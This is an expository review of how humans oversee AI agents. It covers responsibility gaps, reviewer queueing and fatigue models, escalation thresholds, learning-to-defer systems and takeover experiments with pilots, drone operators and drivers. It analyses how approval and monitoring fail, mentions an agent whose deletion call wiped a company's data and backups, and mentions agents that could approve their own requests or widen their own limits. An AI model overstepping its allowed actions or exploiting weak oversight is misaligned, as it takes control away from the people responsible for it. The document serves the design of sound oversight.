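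The agent can often avoid both. It could page a second engineer, or put up a web page that collects customers' email addresses until the shop reopens. The engineer should choose the default for each action beforehand, because an agent that can decide for itself how to interpret silence can in effect approve its own requests.

An approval may also fail to answer the agent's question. When a model in Pochampally's tests ended a task with a question, the researcher always replied with the same approval. The model then went ahead in 97.5 per cent of cases where it had asked a simple permission question, but in only a third of those where it had asked about timing. An agent that needs a usable answer from a half-awake engineer should therefore ask a question that "yes" fully answers.

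### Responsibility when the machine decides better

So far, people have been worth asking only if they catch mistakes or know what the user wants. A different argument would keep some decisions human even if machines made them better. It can be set out in five steps:

1. If a serious decision harms someone, some person should have to answer for it.
2. It is fair to make a person answer only if they had enough control over the decision.
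3. When a machine decides by itself, nobody has that control, and the machine cannot answer for anything.
4. Better results on average do not make up for having nobody to answer.
5. So people should make serious decisions themselves, even where a machine would make fewer mistakes.

The third step describes what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of a machine that learns can't predict its behaviour well enough to be fairly held responsible for it. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for an autonomous weapon's actions, and pointless to blame the weapon.

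The second step requires more control for some kinds of responsibility than for others. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some legal liability needs only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually needs knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A company could therefore owe compensation for its agent's mistake even if it would be wrong to punish the engineer.

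The third step is the easiest to dispute. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can be present without having control, for instance if their job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. They also argue that an absent person can have control if the system meets two conditions.

The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that its behavior would change if they did. One of the paper's examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its test photos but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An agent that keeps the order history only because the folder has the right label has the same weakness.

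The "tracing" condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person who designed or used the system and can properly bear responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a pilot whose aircraft's systems prevent them from avoiding a collision may be responsible for failing to check those systems before the flight. If the pilot did check, the designers may be responsible.

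*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies both conditions to AI agents. Its example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Approving each one would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and an occasional review could come too late. So she sets out rules, values and conditions for escalation beforehand, and revises them after inspecting the results. She has to write down broad commitments, such as keeping unpublished work confidential, because the agent must respect these as well as specific instructions, such as scheduling a particular meeting.

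If the agent causes harm, the person who wrote down the commitments it should follow must explain and justify what happened even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. This would close much of the responsibility gap without requiring her to approve each email. It may not satisfy a victim who wants someone to be at fault, and it works only if the agent follows those commitments.

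### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They argue that risks to people rise as users give up control, that full autonomy adds no clear benefit, and that partly autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

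They reached this view by reviewing products and research and judging how greater autonomy affects each of 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that risks to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy, while efficiency and assistance can improve or worsen. The review relied on structured judgement and didn't measure how often agents cause harm.

The argument is much more plausible with the phrase "beyond predefined constraints" than without it. The paper's table of agent levels leaves the phrase out and classes any model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include ordinary coding agents, even ones confined to a test environment with nothing valuable in it. With the phrase included, the argument supports firm limits more than it supports human approval of particular decisions.

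Mitchell and colleagues also point to a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a strong argument for leaving nuclear launch decisions to humans, because the harm would be immense and irreversible. But catching the error required both separate systems and enough time to compare them, which an engineer with nine seconds wouldn't have.

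They acknowledge that supporters of full autonomy hope it will offset human error and help with problems such as climate change, but they argue that humans should always keep some control, even over a system with general human-level intelligence.

### The outcome-based reply

Someone who judges decisions by their results would reject the fourth step of the argument. Suppose a machine makes 10 harmful mistakes in 1,000 decisions and a person makes 30. Keeping the person means that 20 more people get hurt so that somebody can answer for the mistakes. On this view, a society that wants accountability can make the machine's owner pay compensation and still use the machine.

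*Builder, Defender, Breaker* supports part of this reply. It argues that people need to decide what a system is for, answer for it and be able to stop it, and that they can do all this without approving individual actions. It also predicts that when volume is high, auditing a sample of the actions an agent takes within set bounds will catch more errors than approving every action. The paper proposes to test this hypothesis, but even if it holds, an audit can't restore data an agent has already deleted.

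The reply depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as a mistake. That is a reasonable assumption when deciding whether a file is an old log, but much less so when deciding which customers to turn away, because there may be no correct answer to count errors against. A machine's record may also come from familiar cases, so its advantage could disappear in a new one.

The responsibility argument is most convincing for choices about values and decisions about the agent's own limits, but it doesn't justify keeping every serious decision human. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reserves three decisions for people: changing a system's requirements, changing the action envelope and accepting the remaining risk. An agent that could widen its own envelope would soon make the other restrictions meaningless. These decisions also rarely need an answer within five minutes.

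### A person who only absorbs the blame

Putting a person in charge of a decision doesn't ensure that they control it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with the media coverage of them, and introduces the term "moral crumple zone" for a person left to absorb the blame. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary from EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

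A rule that a human must sign off on every deletion could easily make someone answerable for decisions they don't control. The company could point to a named person for each decision, which seems to satisfy the first step of the responsibility argument. But if that person has seconds to decide and sees only a short description, they lack the control that the second step requires.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers a practical way to detect when human approval is only a formality. A reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make errors isn't really reviewing. The company can also slip in a few requests it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewer stops. If the reviewer stops almost none, whoever designed the approval process and kept it running should be held mainly responsible for the next bad deletion.

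## Models of a supervisor with limited time and attention

The cost rule for when to ask a human treats the reviewer's reply time and catch rate as fixed. In practice, both depend on how many other requests the reviewer has, which depends partly on the rule. Formal models that draw on queueing theory, research on robot control and machine learning can account for this, though most use simulated people.

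### Enough time for one decision

A human decision is possible only if:

**time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act**

Suppose a disk will be full in 12 minutes. The engineer takes five minutes to answer the page, four to work out what is happening and one to choose a fix, and the fix takes another minute to work. The total is 11 minutes, which is just in time. If another alert keeps the engineer busy for the first three minutes, the fix will work two minutes too late.

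Under management by consent, the supervisor has to decide before waiting does serious harm. When the system uses management by exception, the supervisor has to step in before the action becomes impossible to undo, which left nine seconds at PocketOS.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run. It defines an action's "reversibility window" as the time in which someone can still undo the action without growing costs. In its worked example, software suspends any purchase order of €50,000 or more and gives a manager 600 seconds to approve, refuse or change it. If nobody replies in time, the software refuses the order.

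Making the person faster is often the least useful way to meet the time condition. An engineer who answers in four minutes instead of five saves one minute. An agent that warns when the disk is 70 per cent full might give the engineer an hour to respond, and one that moves files to a holding area instead of deleting them might give the engineer a day.

### Enough time for all of them

A reviewer can keep up only if the number of requests per hour, multiplied by the minutes each one takes, stays below 60. If each request takes 45 seconds, 100 requests per hour create 75 minutes of work. The reviewer can clear only 80 of them, so the queue grows by 20 every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 160 requests are waiting, which would take another two hours to clear.

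*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) compares the same product of volume and review time with the reviewers' capacity, but also lets each grow. Suppose the number of requests grows by 50 per cent a year and the time needed to review each one grows by 10 per cent a year. The load then rises by 65 per cent a year, and a reviewer who is busy half the time today will run out of time in about 17 months.

Staying below 60 minutes is necessary but not sufficient, because requests arrive irregularly. Besanson uses a standard queueing formula that assumes random arrivals and varying review times. For one reviewer who takes 45 seconds on average, it gives these waits:

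| Requests per hour | Share of the hour spent reviewing | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 45 seconds |
| 60 | 75% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 72 | 90% | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
| 76 | 95% | 14 minutes 15 seconds |
| 80 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

Going from 72 to 76 requests an hour more than doubles the wait. If a second reviewer shared the queue, the two could handle 100 requests an hour with an average wait of about 29 seconds.

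The average wait can also be misleading. At 72 requests an hour it is well inside a ten-minute limit, but about 24 per cent of requests would wait longer than ten minutes. A system that refuses by default would turn these down before anyone had looked at them.

Real waits are probably longer still, because one fault can stop several agents at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robotics paper, uses measurements of a single robot to estimate that one operator with ten robots would be busy 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. According to the paper, these averages give no upper bound on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

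An organisation that gives more work to AI can speed up individual tasks and still make everyone wait longer. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), an AI system produces a draft using almost no human time, but a person still has to review it, and the task may come back later if the reviewer misses an error.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can effectively control. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to put it right:

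**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

If an agent works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, its supervisor can help nine others while it works, so the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is ten. The idea comes from Olsen and Wood, who had people direct simulated robots in a search task. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though Olsen and Wood expected that number to depend heavily on the task.

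The formula assumes that the supervisor turns to each machine as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct this by adding waiting time to interaction time:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

If each agent in the example waits two minutes for attention, the fan-out drops from ten to four. An agent may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because the supervisor has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed the problem. It also waits while the supervisor decides what to do, but the formula already counts this as interaction time.

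In their drone simulation, waiting time lowered the estimates by up to 67 per cent. Even under management by exception, it lowered them by 36 per cent, because the supervisor still has to notice when something goes wrong.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. A reviewer who takes 45 seconds per request reaches that threshold at 56 requests an hour, well below the 80 at which the queue becomes unmanageable.

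Even the corrected formula gives only an upper limit. It assumes identical machines that work independently. A planner also can't look up the waiting time, because it grows as the supervisor takes on more machines. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that older fan-out models are too optimistic because their variables mix what the robot can do with how the human behaves. For example, an agent might seem to have a long neglect time only because nobody noticed its mistakes.

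Better tools can raise the number of agents one person can supervise. In a study of 16 people supervising coding agents, *ParallelPilot* (2026) found that an interface for planning and tracking the work let them run more agents at once and finish more tasks. Some participants felt less familiar with the code afterwards, so a supervisor who runs more agents may need longer to understand a problem when one of them asks for help.

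### When more escalation lets more through

A reviewer can keep up with the queue and still stop paying attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how this inattention affects a policy of asking the reviewer more often.

Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server, and deliberately included many hard cases. Of these, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 needed blocking. The last two groups, 83 actions in all, count as dangerous in the model. Fixed rules and a language model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run without review, and the rest go to the reviewer.

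A formula sets the share of dangerous actions that the simulated reviewer catches. The share is 100 per cent up to a set capacity, then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 98 per cent of dangerous actions at the 26th review, 50 per cent at the 50th and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

Turan tried different thresholds and recorded the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because they skipped review or because the tired reviewer missed them.

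| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through with full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with about 35 at the best threshold.

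A high threshold keeps the reviewer fresh, but many dangerous actions never reach them. A lower threshold catches some of these but also sends the reviewer more safe actions, and each review leaves them more tired for every later action. Late in the session, the reviewer would miss 80 per cent of dangerous actions, so letting a low-scoring action skip review loses little and leaves the reviewer fresher for the next one.

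The best rate of 64 per cent still means 80 reviews, far more than the capacity of 25. The rate is high partly because the risk scores are poor at separating safe actions from dangerous ones in such a hard set. To review every dangerous action, the system would have to escalate nearly every safe one. The rate is also high because a tired reviewer who catches a fifth of dangerous actions is better than no reviewer.

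The result follows from the decline that Turan assumed and nobody measured in people. In this model, a reviewer who never tired would catch everything, so full escalation would be best. Turan acknowledges this and defends only the shape of the curve, not the exact percentages. In tests of people supervising AI agents, catch rates do fall, but they start far below 100 per cent.

The labels are open to dispute too. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and one called 87 actions safe while another called only 45 safe. In the results, an unapproved test deployment also counts the same as a wiped disk, and the simulated reviewer works without breaks.

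Staffing matters as much as fatigue. If five reviewers, each with a capacity of 25, split the actions equally, they would catch every dangerous one, and escalating every action would again be the best policy. The model therefore supports escalating less often only when a company can't divide the reviews among more people.

### Deferring to an expert who tires

"Learning to defer" is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns whether to answer a question itself or pass it to a human expert. In the simplest version, it defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. The system must therefore estimate the expert's accuracy, which most earlier methods treated as constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83 per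 cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning.

The simple rule also doesn't account for workload limits, so if one analyst is better than everyone else, that analyst gets every case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, designed a system called DeCCaF to avoid this. It estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, then assigns a whole batch at once to minimise the cost of errors without exceeding anyone's limit.

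Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average and clearly beat an earlier method in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than assigning cases at random. They also warn that such a system could give the best analysts the hardest cases and so make their records look worse.

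DeCCaF limits how much each person does but assumes that their skill stays the same. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, which tracks how many cases a person has already handled. It learns to maximise the accuracy of the human and AI together while keeping the share of cases sent to the human within a budget. The simulated human improves briefly while warming up, but after that, each case they handle makes them less accurate on later ones.

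Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, using a score that roughly averages accuracy over every possible split of work between human and AI. On everyday objects it scored 74.0, against 71.0 for the next-best method, and on the other three sets it led by about one to one and a half points. When they trained each method for a particular pattern of fatigue, FALCON led by 0.8 points for a person who hardly tired and 5 points for one who tired quickly. FALCON did better in simulation, but the improvement depends on people tiring roughly as the fatigue curve assumes.

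Mou and colleagues let the system learn from the expert's past answers rather than fixing the curve in advance. They trained it on simulated experts, then replayed 200 real answers from each of three people who had labelled images. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points higher than with a method that ignored time, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning when accuracy usually drops. Recent feedback mattered more when an expert departed from the usual pattern.

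The system gets that feedback only on cases it defers. If it has stopped deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect when the expert has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest that it occasionally defer a case to check. For the engineer, a few test requests after a break might serve the same purpose.

These systems only partly fit the supervision of agents. They choose between a human's answer and a machine's, so they let the machine answer more often when the human is tired. That makes sense for labelling a photograph, but an agent about to delete data can often wait for the human instead.

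### Setting the rule and the staffing together

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model an AI system that sends a task to a fixed team of reviewers if its risk exceeds a threshold, and otherwise handles it alone. They prove that the best threshold rises as the backlog grows, because each new request delays everything behind it. When the AI becomes less reliable, the threshold should fall, provided the added risk outweighs the added congestion. A team therefore needs spare capacity on ordinary days, since a failing AI will send it far more work.

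Wang and Rachev add a safety limit, a level of risk above which a person must always review the task, so that a long queue alone can't let a dangerous action through. They prove that if the limit requires more reviews than the team can complete in the long run, no rule can both respect the limit and keep the queue from growing forever. The only remedies are to add reviewers or reduce the number of tasks.

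Besanson similarly concludes that a company can't set an escalation rule separately from the staffing behind it. If the expected wait for a reviewer is longer than the time in which an action can be undone, the company has to add reviewers, escalate earlier, block that kind of action outright, or refuse it when nobody can answer in time.

A rule such as "a person must approve every deletion within ten minutes" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies how many requests to expect and who will answer them. At 72 requests an hour, one reviewer would start too late on about a quarter of them. With two reviewers, the average wait would be about 11 seconds, and they would almost never miss the limit. These figures assume that both reviewers are at their desks. If both are asleep and need five minutes to answer a page, half of the ten minutes will pass before either reads the request.

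## Experiments with pilots, drone operators and drivers

Formal models have to assume how often a supervisor notices that a machine is about to do the wrong thing. In 2001, researchers tested this with 30 airline pilots working under management by consent. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, and each descent contained a different conflict. Some conflicts were within the instruction itself, such as a request for a height and a speed that the aircraft could not reach together. In others, the flight computer proposed an unsuitable way of carrying out a sound instruction.

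The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the computer go ahead. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the computer carried out the instruction, and were most likely to miss such a fault when the computer did more than they expected. The researchers blamed the computer's poor feedback and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

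Someone who checks a proposal for the steps they expect will probably notice a missing step sooner than an extra one. An AI agent's command can easily contain extra steps, such as side effects that its description leaves out. For example, the call that deleted PocketOS's data also deleted the backups. A request for approval should therefore list everything the action will change as well as the agent's goal.

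The 206 airline pilots surveyed tended to prefer management by exception when time was short. About 78 per cent said that automation had surprised them at some point, and many thought it was too easy to override, too hard, or both. Switching to management by exception doesn't make a conflict any easier to see, though. The experiment tested only management by consent, so it can't show which arrangement is safer when time is short.

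### Stepping in too early or too late

Under management by exception, a supervisor has to decide when to intervene. Dekker and Woods (*To Intervene or not to Intervene*, 1999) studied a proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes and keep their own distance from each other, with air traffic controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. No such system existed yet, so the researchers taught the proposed rules to working controllers, pilots and flight dispatchers and gave them simulated incidents to resolve together, such as a thunderstorm or a loss of cabin pressure.

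The controllers found stepping in early appealing but hard to justify, because it held up traffic and added to their own work. If they waited, they had to take over partway through a situation that might be getting worse. Dekker and Woods argue that computer alerts don't solve this problem, because designers typically set the threshold so that alerts come either too early or too late.

They also distinguish alerts about anomalies from alerts about exceptions. An anomaly is something unusual in the process itself, while an exception is a judgement that whoever is in charge isn't handling it well. A disk that is 90 per cent full is an anomaly, but the engineer can leave it alone if the agent is compressing old logs and space is recovering. If the agent has restarted the same server four times without success, the engineer should probably step in, even if every reading is still within its limits.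 An agent's paging rules could therefore include failed repairs.

This evidence comes from professionals' responses to invented incidents, so it describes a dilemma but doesn't measure how often people get it wrong. Dekker and Woods cite a similar problem in real workplaces. According to a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, supervisors often let faults grow because they couldn't see what the automation was doing or tell how their own actions would interfere with it.

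### Four drones and one operator

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) compared consent, exception and manual control more directly. Each participant supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy a list of targets on schedule. The 12 participants were mostly students and junior officers, and nine of them had flown aircraft. The researchers assigned three people to each of four levels of automation and trained them for at least 90 minutes.

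Everyone then completed two half-hour sessions. Seven events forced a change of plan in the slower session, compared with 13 in the faster one, where two or three could arrive within a minute.

| Level on the ten-level scale | What the computer did | Results in the faster session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Showed the schedule as a table | Middling scores, and the most targets wrongly destroyed |
| 2 | Showed the schedule as a timeline | Middling scores, and few targets wrongly destroyed |
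| 4 | Also predicted busy periods and suggested which deadline to postpone | The lowest scores, and few targets wrongly destroyed |
| 6 | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds | The highest scores, but more targets wrongly destroyed than at levels 2 and 4 |

The poor result at level 4 surprised the researchers, who had expected its warnings to help. Operators who saw a future bottleneck tried to rearrange the whole schedule to remove it. They kept asking for postponements until the last moment, while other drones went unattended. In the slower session, with more time to recover, they did about as well as everyone else. An agent that shows an engineer every problem it expects in the next hour could cause the same trouble during an outage. The researchers caution that the result may depend on their design, which didn't limit the number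 of warnings or show how uncertain each one was.

An operator made a critical error if a drone fired on a target that commanders had already taken off the list. Together, the 12 operators made one such error in the slower session and seven in the faster one. Each operator had roughly two chances to make the error in the slower session and three in the faster one, so the error rate rose from about 4 to 19 per cent. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that a difference this large would be unlikely if tempo had no effect.

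The operators who fired manually wrongly destroyed the most targets. Management by exception led to more of these errors only in comparison with levels 2 and 4, a qualification that the report's summary omits. There were eight errors in total, so the differences between levels could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a faster tempo causes mistakes, but it provides very little evidence about whether management by exception causes more of them than management by consent.

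Operators at level 6 correctly cancelled 13 actions, but used the veto button for only five. For the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. The researchers see this as a sign that those operators understood the situation and weren't just reacting to a countdown. They attribute the remaining errors to complacency, because operators left the firing to the computer without watching it closely.

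The most useful measurement for anyone supervising several agents is how long the drones waited for attention, and why. In the slower session, 63 per cent of the waiting time arose because the operator hadn't noticed a problem, rising to 72 per cent in the faster one. Only 5 and 11 per cent came from drones queuing while the operator dealt with another. One operator left a drone circling for more than seven minutes and missed its three remaining targets. A calculation based only on how many requests arrive and how long each takes would miss most of the waiting, because it leaves out failures of monitoring.

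The researchers measured situation awareness by asking the operators questions and by having observers rate them. The two measures didn't agree, so the researchers kept only the ratings. These were partly based on the same waits and missed targets that situation awareness was supposed to explain. With three people per level, one unusually good or bad operator could also change the ranking.

### What 18 experiments show about breakdowns

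Pooling experiments is one way to compensate for small samples. The 2014 meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined combined 18 experiments comparing different amounts of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one of the four stages of a task or took over a later stage.

The experiments measured different things, such as decision accuracy in one and the time to find a fault in another, so the researchers converted the results into rankings. They then used Kendall's tau to compare the systems' ranking by automation with their ranking by performance. Without ties, tau is the number of pairs of systems in which the more automated one performed better, minus the number in which it performed worse, divided by the total number of pairs.

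Suppose an experiment tests three systems, which form three pairs. If the more automated system does better in two pairs and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or +.33. A tau of +1 means that performance always improved with automation, and −1 means that it always worsened. The researchers then averaged tau across the experiments.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
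|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance once people had to do the job themselves, which fits Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without practice. More automation also seemed to reduce workload and situation awareness, although those results were weaker and less consistent.

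The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. Tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that people keep better track of the situation when they choose the action themselves. If so, an agent that explains why the disk is full and lets the engineer choose the repair would keep the engineer in better practice than one that recommends a repair.

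The −.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from a Berlin laboratory where two of the meta-analysis's authors worked.

Ranks also leave out the size of each difference. A system that slowed people down by one second gets the same rank as one that slowed them down by a minute, so tau doesn't measure how much performance a supervisor would lose. The researchers treated any difference that wasn't statistically significant as a tie, which hides real effects in small experiments. They also gave every experiment equal weight. The direction of the trade-off is fairly believable, but nobody could use these numbers to calculate how much to automate.

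In one of the two Berlin experiments, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Some worked without help, and the others had one of three aids: one only diagnosed faults, one also listed the repair steps, and one carried out the whole repair once the student approved it. All three aids improved performance while they were working. After the aids failed completely, only students who had used the most automated one had trouble going back to manual control. That aid used management by consent, so approving repairs evidently wasn't enough to keep students in practice.

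Students with any of the three aids sometimes accepted a wrong diagnosis. In earlier experiments with the same simulation, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants had done so, mostly without checking all the information they needed. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues also found signs that some people saw the contradictory information but discounted it, and that others looked at it without taking it in. A log showing that an engineer opened the right screen before approving an action therefore doesn't prove that the engineer checked it.

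They also describe a 2002 experiment that suggests the opposite. Participants whose aid acted unless they vetoed it spent longer checking its diagnoses than those whose aid only gave recommendations, and did better after a breakdown. The countdown before the aid acted may have made them more careful, but it also changed the time pressure they were under, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

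### Wrong advice and short deadlines

Experiments that vary time pressure directly don't clearly show that people in a hurry accept more bad advice. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

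| Viewing time | Answers changed after seeing the system's | Final accuracy | Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 17.7% | 77.6% | 44.4% |
| 5 seconds | 17.0% | 79.3% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | 14.8% | 79.8% | 31.1% |

People who had less time relied more on the system, and this mostly helped them, because the system was usually right. Wrong advice seemed to do more damage at 2 and 5 seconds than at 10, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference.

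The results show more clearly that the reviewers reduced accuracy. In 1,000 comparisons, the system alone would make about 77 errors, and the system with a reviewer about 211. Reviewers accepted some of its mistakes and overruled many of its correct answers. They were untrained and couldn't look at the photographs again after seeing the system's answer. An engineer would be in a similar position if they had to approve an agent's action from memory after the relevant screen had changed.

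Bad AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from an AI system. They had a time limit for half of the images. The AI improved their overall performance, but in about 7 per cent of cases an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing bad advice. Some of those changes might have happened anyway, since people rarely give the same estimate twice.

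Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own, and more when they were short of time. More experienced experts relied on it less. For an agent's supervisor, the size of an error can matter more than the number of errors, so losses could grow under time pressure even if the supervisor catches the same share of errors.

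Earlier research is also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and another in which they depended on it less. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), time pressure had no detectable effect on how much people depended on an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time. People were more accurate without the aid, so they had good reason not to rely on it. The researchers add that some earlier experiments used much tighter deadlines, which may have left people with little choice. How people respond to a deadline probably depends on how good the advice is and whether they have any time to check it.

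Military decision aids raise the same question with higher stakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that US forces reportedly used AI in the war against Iran to get targeting information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The paper's experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 young civilians in nine countries who had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

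In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested. The researchers suggest that military training and familiarity with AI explain the difference. Cadets may also have been better at the task, since they got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and civilians got 52 per cent, barely above chance. A gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they had surveyed the civilians three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

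The researchers report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This would be a serious problem if true, but the figure is hard to trust because it probably includes people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had no reason to change it. The number of trials behind it is about what one would expect if it covered every easy round with AI advice. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of the deadline, so it shows how the two groups differed when they had to decide quickly, but not how either would have done with more time.

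### How long drivers need to take over

The largest body of evidence on deadlines comes from cars that drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle. Takeover time is the time from the car's request that the driver take over, or from the appearance of the hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The time budget is how long the driver has before the automation reaches its limit.

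Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. According to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Drivers were faster in urgent situations, when the car used sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

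Drivers also took longer to take over when they had more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Eriksson and Stanton that gives average takeover times for the four most common time budgets.

| Time budget | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

A driver who takes three seconds to react may therefore be able to react faster, but one who reacts in one second because a crash is imminent may steer badly. Some of the research that Zhang and colleagues review suggests that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, and that ten is adequate.

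Average response times are a poor basis for a deadline because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) notes that the drivers who crash are among these outliers. An on-call engineer who usually answers in five minutes may occasionally take forty, so a safe default has to cover the longer delay too.

People also need time to regain control after they begin to respond. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022), drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to respond and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. Regaining control took up to 21.2 seconds. An engineer who acknowledges a page has only begun to respond, so an agent shouldn't treat "looking now" as a sign that someone has taken over.

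Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that takeovers improve as warning time rises above what the driver needs, then get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Similarly, if an agent pages an engineer when a disk is 70 per cent full, the engineer has plenty of time to act but may go back to sleep because nothing is wrong yet. The message should probably include when the disk will be full and what the agent will do then.

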